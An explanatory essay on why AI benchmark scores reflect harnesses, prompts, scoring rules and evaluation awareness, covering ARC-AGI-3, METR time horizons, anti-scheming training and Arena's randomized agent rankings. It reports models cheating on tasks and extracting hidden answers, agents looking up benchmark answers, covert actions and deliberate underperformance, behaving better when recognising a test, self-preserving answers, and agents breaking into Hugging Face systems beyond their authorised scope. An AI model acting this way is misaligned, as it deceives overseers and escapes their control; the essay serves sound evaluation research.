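- the harness, meaning the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions
- the wording of the prompt
- the computing budget
- the scoring rule
- whether the model has already seen the test items or their answers
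- whether the model recognises that it is being tested

Comparing two published scores to see which model is better is therefore an observational comparison. The choice of model is the intervention, and whoever ran each test decided everything else on the list for their own reasons.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the organisation behind the test, ARC Prize, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on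 ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The usual headline compares scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort levels. The table works like a factorial design and shows a large interaction between effort and harness. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only about three with the adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The adapter runs also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for maximum effort.

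News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The gap splits in the same way as the monitoring tool's observed difference:

Astra with adapter − Sol with standard = (Astra with standard − Sol with standard) + (Astra with adapter − Astra with standard)

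99.9 − 7.8 = 54.9 + 37.2

So the two models differ by about 55 points on the same harness. The other 37 of the 92 points come from changing the harness and, to a lesser extent, the effort level.

OpenAI had already found that Sol's score depended heavily on the harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The two scores don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI changed both at once.

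OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It has an interest in that advice, but its argument is reasonable. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning may lower their scores more than a rival's. Using the same harness for every model removes one difference between the tests, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and the adapter score is more relevant to customers who will use OpenAI's context management.

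The harness doesn't always affect the score this much. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost a lot even when success rates were similar.

### Prompts, budgets and leaked answers

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tried to make agent scores comparable by using shared software for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Only two of those benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the models with the same *scaffold*, their word for an agent's prompts, tools and control logic.

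Several causes of a model's score don't normally appear on a leaderboard. One benchmark's prompt included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes withheld answers even though it had found the right information, which lowered its accuracy. More reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of the runs used to compare effort levels, so increasing it doesn't reliably help. Some providers also replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, so two scores under one name may belong to different models.

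Some agents looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. One scaffold leaked data about the test, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only by inspecting the logs after they had paid for the runs. They excluded that scaffold's results.

Seeing the test items during training can have a similar effect. Suppose a model can solve 50% of new problems, but has seen 30% of the test and solves 90% of that part. Its score will be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%, and nobody can tell from the total that 12 points came from exposure.

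Developers can also choose which result to publish. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points too high on average.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a software package that lets researchers isolate some of these causes by changing an agent's tools, instructions or memory one at a time. The approach comes from audits of online platforms, in which researchers create fake accounts that differ in a single attribute.

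### Three time horizons from the same runs

The scoring rule can change a result even when the model and its answers stay the same. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

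| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

For example, a hypothetical model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on six, solves two honestly and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the attempts that involved cheating are excluded.

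Dropping the attempts in which the model cheated has the same weakness as dropout in an experiment. The model's behavior determines which attempts are removed, and it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. For Sol, dropping these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a passing result by any means. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats.

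Sol's rank depends on this choice too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models.

Less visible choices can also affect a score. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, so the mistake had made progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change in scoring in April. ARC Prize had compared models with the second-best human on each level and now compares them with the median human, which is an easier standard. When a language model does the grading, the choice of grader also affects the score, since Arena found that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more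 often than humans do.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It gives a rival explanation whenever safety training improves a model's score, because the training may have taught the model to behave well only when it recognises a test. If a is the share of tests the model recognises, then:

misbehaviour in tests = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

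Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and 12% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 3%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model could still misbehave 12% of the time.

Testers already treat this as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

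The best-known attempt to separate the two explanations is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

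But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove statements recognising the test, then let the models continue. Covert actions became less common when the statements were added and more common when they were removed. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement.

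Test recognition could explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert action, from 13% to 0.4%, only if o3 recognised almost every test after training. Suppose o3 was at least as likely to act covertly when it didn't recognise a test as when it did. Its rate in unrecognised tests before training was then at least 13%. If training left that rate unchanged, o3 would have to recognise at least 97% of tests (1 − 0.4 ÷ 13) to reach an overall rate of 0.4%. That is possible if o3 recognised many tests without saying so, but it seems more likely that training reduced covert action and o3 also recognised some tests.

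Researchers can keep only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but the model might still have recognised one. Anthropic chose the main case studies in a post on its Alignment Science Blog this way, and warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Selecting runs can also introduce bias, because training affects which tests a model recognises. The tests that go unrecognised after training may be the ones that offered little temptation in the first place.

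Several studies in 2026 changed awareness directly, often by *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers inside a model while it runs. If h stands for those numbers at one layer, v for the pattern and λ for its strength, steering changes h to h + λv.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of being tested reduced its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%. The share of responses with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. Steering away from awareness hardly changed the rate of self-preserving answers, which the paper presents as evidence that awareness had not been hiding worse behaviour. That interpretation is reasonable for this model, but the model mentioned tests so rarely without steering that there may have been little awareness to remove. A model that often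 recognises tests could respond differently.

Steering may also change more than researchers intend. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering with patterns linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS-20b about as much as steering with patterns linked to scheming. So if steering changes both awareness and behaviour, awareness may not have caused the change in behaviour, because sycophancy could affect both. Stronger steering can also make a model's output random, which could lower its misbehaviour rate simply because the model no longer does anything coherent.

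A simpler method is to tell the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model built to produce a particular marker when it was aware of being tested but did not say so. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, and worked better than steering. Telling it that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A real model may not believe either statement, and it has no such marker to show researchers whether it does.

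These experiments can show that recognising a test changes how a model behaves in it. If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress that recognition, the original score was too favourable. If it doesn't rise, the suppression may have failed, or the model may behave well whether or not it recognises the test. Neither result gives the rate of misbehaviour in real use, where the tasks and incentives also differ.

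Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Assigning models to real users at random

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using real work. Agent Arena, which Arena introduced in 2026, gives people a free-form agent for tasks such as writing code or researching a topic, and chooses the model behind it at random. The user doesn't learn which model it is, so a model's reputation can't influence the ratings.

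Each model's score is a treatment effect compared with an average over all the models:

effect of model m = E[Y(m)] − Σₖ qₖ E[Y(k)]

Y is the outcome of a session, and qₖ is the weight of model k in the average. Arena usually gives every model the same weight.

It may not assign every model equally often, however, so it needs a form of inverse probability weighting. In the usual form, each session gets the weight w = q ÷ p, where p is the probability of being assigned that session's model:

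estimated average = Σ(w × Y) ÷ Σw

Suppose three models succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of sessions, and Arena assigns them with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The plain average over sessions is 56%, because the weakest model appears most often. With equal weights the average is 60%, so the weakest model's effect, measured as its difference from the average, is −10 points instead of −6.

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimator *self-normalised*, which reduces the error from uneven numbers of sessions. If the three models happen to get 580, 210 and 210 of 1,000 sessions, dividing by 1,000 gives 61.6%, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 60.3%. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking stays current as models and users change.

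At launch, Arena averaged the effects on five signals:

- *Confirmed success*: the user's last click on a task was approval, not disapproval.
- *Praise vs. complaint*: the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint.
- *Steerability*: when the user corrected the agent, the user accepted the fix.
- *Bash recovery*: after causing an error with a typed command, the agent needed few further commands to get one to work.
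- *Tool hallucination*: the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, which counts against it.

By 13 August, the ranking covered 49 models and nearly 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5 was at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%, each at one of its higher effort settings, according to Arena (2026).

On 18 November Arena revised the method, and the index now averages four equally weighted signals (Arena, 2026). Arena dropped tool hallucination and replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability", and confirmed success became "task completion". Arena's help page defines bash reliability both as whether the agent causes a command to fail and as how many retries it needs afterwards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that many models shifted under the new definition, although they had not changed themselves. A model's score can also fall when a stronger model joins and raises the average.

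Random assignment makes these comparisons much more trustworthy than most leaderboards, but two of the launch signals lose some of that advantage. Steerability counts only sessions in which the user corrected the agent, and the model affects which sessions those are. Suppose two models both repair 90% of easy mistakes and 40% of hard ones. The first makes 100 of each and repairs 130 of 200, or 65%. The second is better because it makes only the 100 hard mistakes, but it repairs 40% of them and so scores lower. Bash recovery has the same problem because it is measured only after an error, and the model affects which errors occur.

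Arena may also switch to another model during a session if a response is likely to fail. This is a form of non-compliance. If Arena credited the whole session to the replacement, or left these sessions out, models that often fail would look better than they are.

The more basic limit is that the signals measure user satisfaction and tool errors, which are intermediate outcomes at best for anyone worried about harm. A user may approve a program with a serious security flaw, or praise an agent before noticing that it deleted a file they needed. The Arena Alignment Index, which Arena launched in October with 27 models and 90,000 sessions, comes closer to measuring harm. It counts unauthorised actions, false claims about what the user said, and claims that unfinished work is done, but it doesn't measure how much damage these failures cause.

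Arena's users also chose to use the platform. Hospitals and banks would probably not give confidential work to an unnamed model, so the average effect may not hold for their tasks. It also may not hold for another harness, because Arena randomised only the main model at launch, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a harness can matter.

### From a score to a claim about deployment

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. A company that wants to give Astra access to its databases might conclude from this that Astra will respect its permissions.

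Before relying on the figure, the company would need to know how many runs produced it, because zero violations in 300 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. The company would also need the exact model version, harness, prompt and computing budget, and evidence that its own setup is similar. The 48% describes Sol without the safeguards that customers normally have, so the fall to zero doesn't measure how much a customer would reduce risk by changing models.

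The company should ask how the scorer detected violations and whether it could miss subtle ones. It also needs to know whether Astra had trained on similar situations, how often Astra recognised the test, and whether violations appeared when researchers altered Astra's awareness of being tested. An evaluation modelled on a widely reported incident may be easy to recognise.

Even good answers would show only how Astra behaves in that kind of test. To support a claim about deployment, the company needs evidence that the test predicts incidents in real use, for instance that earlier models with lower scores also caused fewer incidents among comparable customers. Sawarni and colleagues add that a benchmark result alone cannot show whether intervening at a particular moment would prevent a failure. If the company wants to know whether it can stop reviewing Astra's actions, it should randomly choose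 which of its less dangerous sessions to keep reviewing, then compare incident rates in the reviewed and unreviewed ones.
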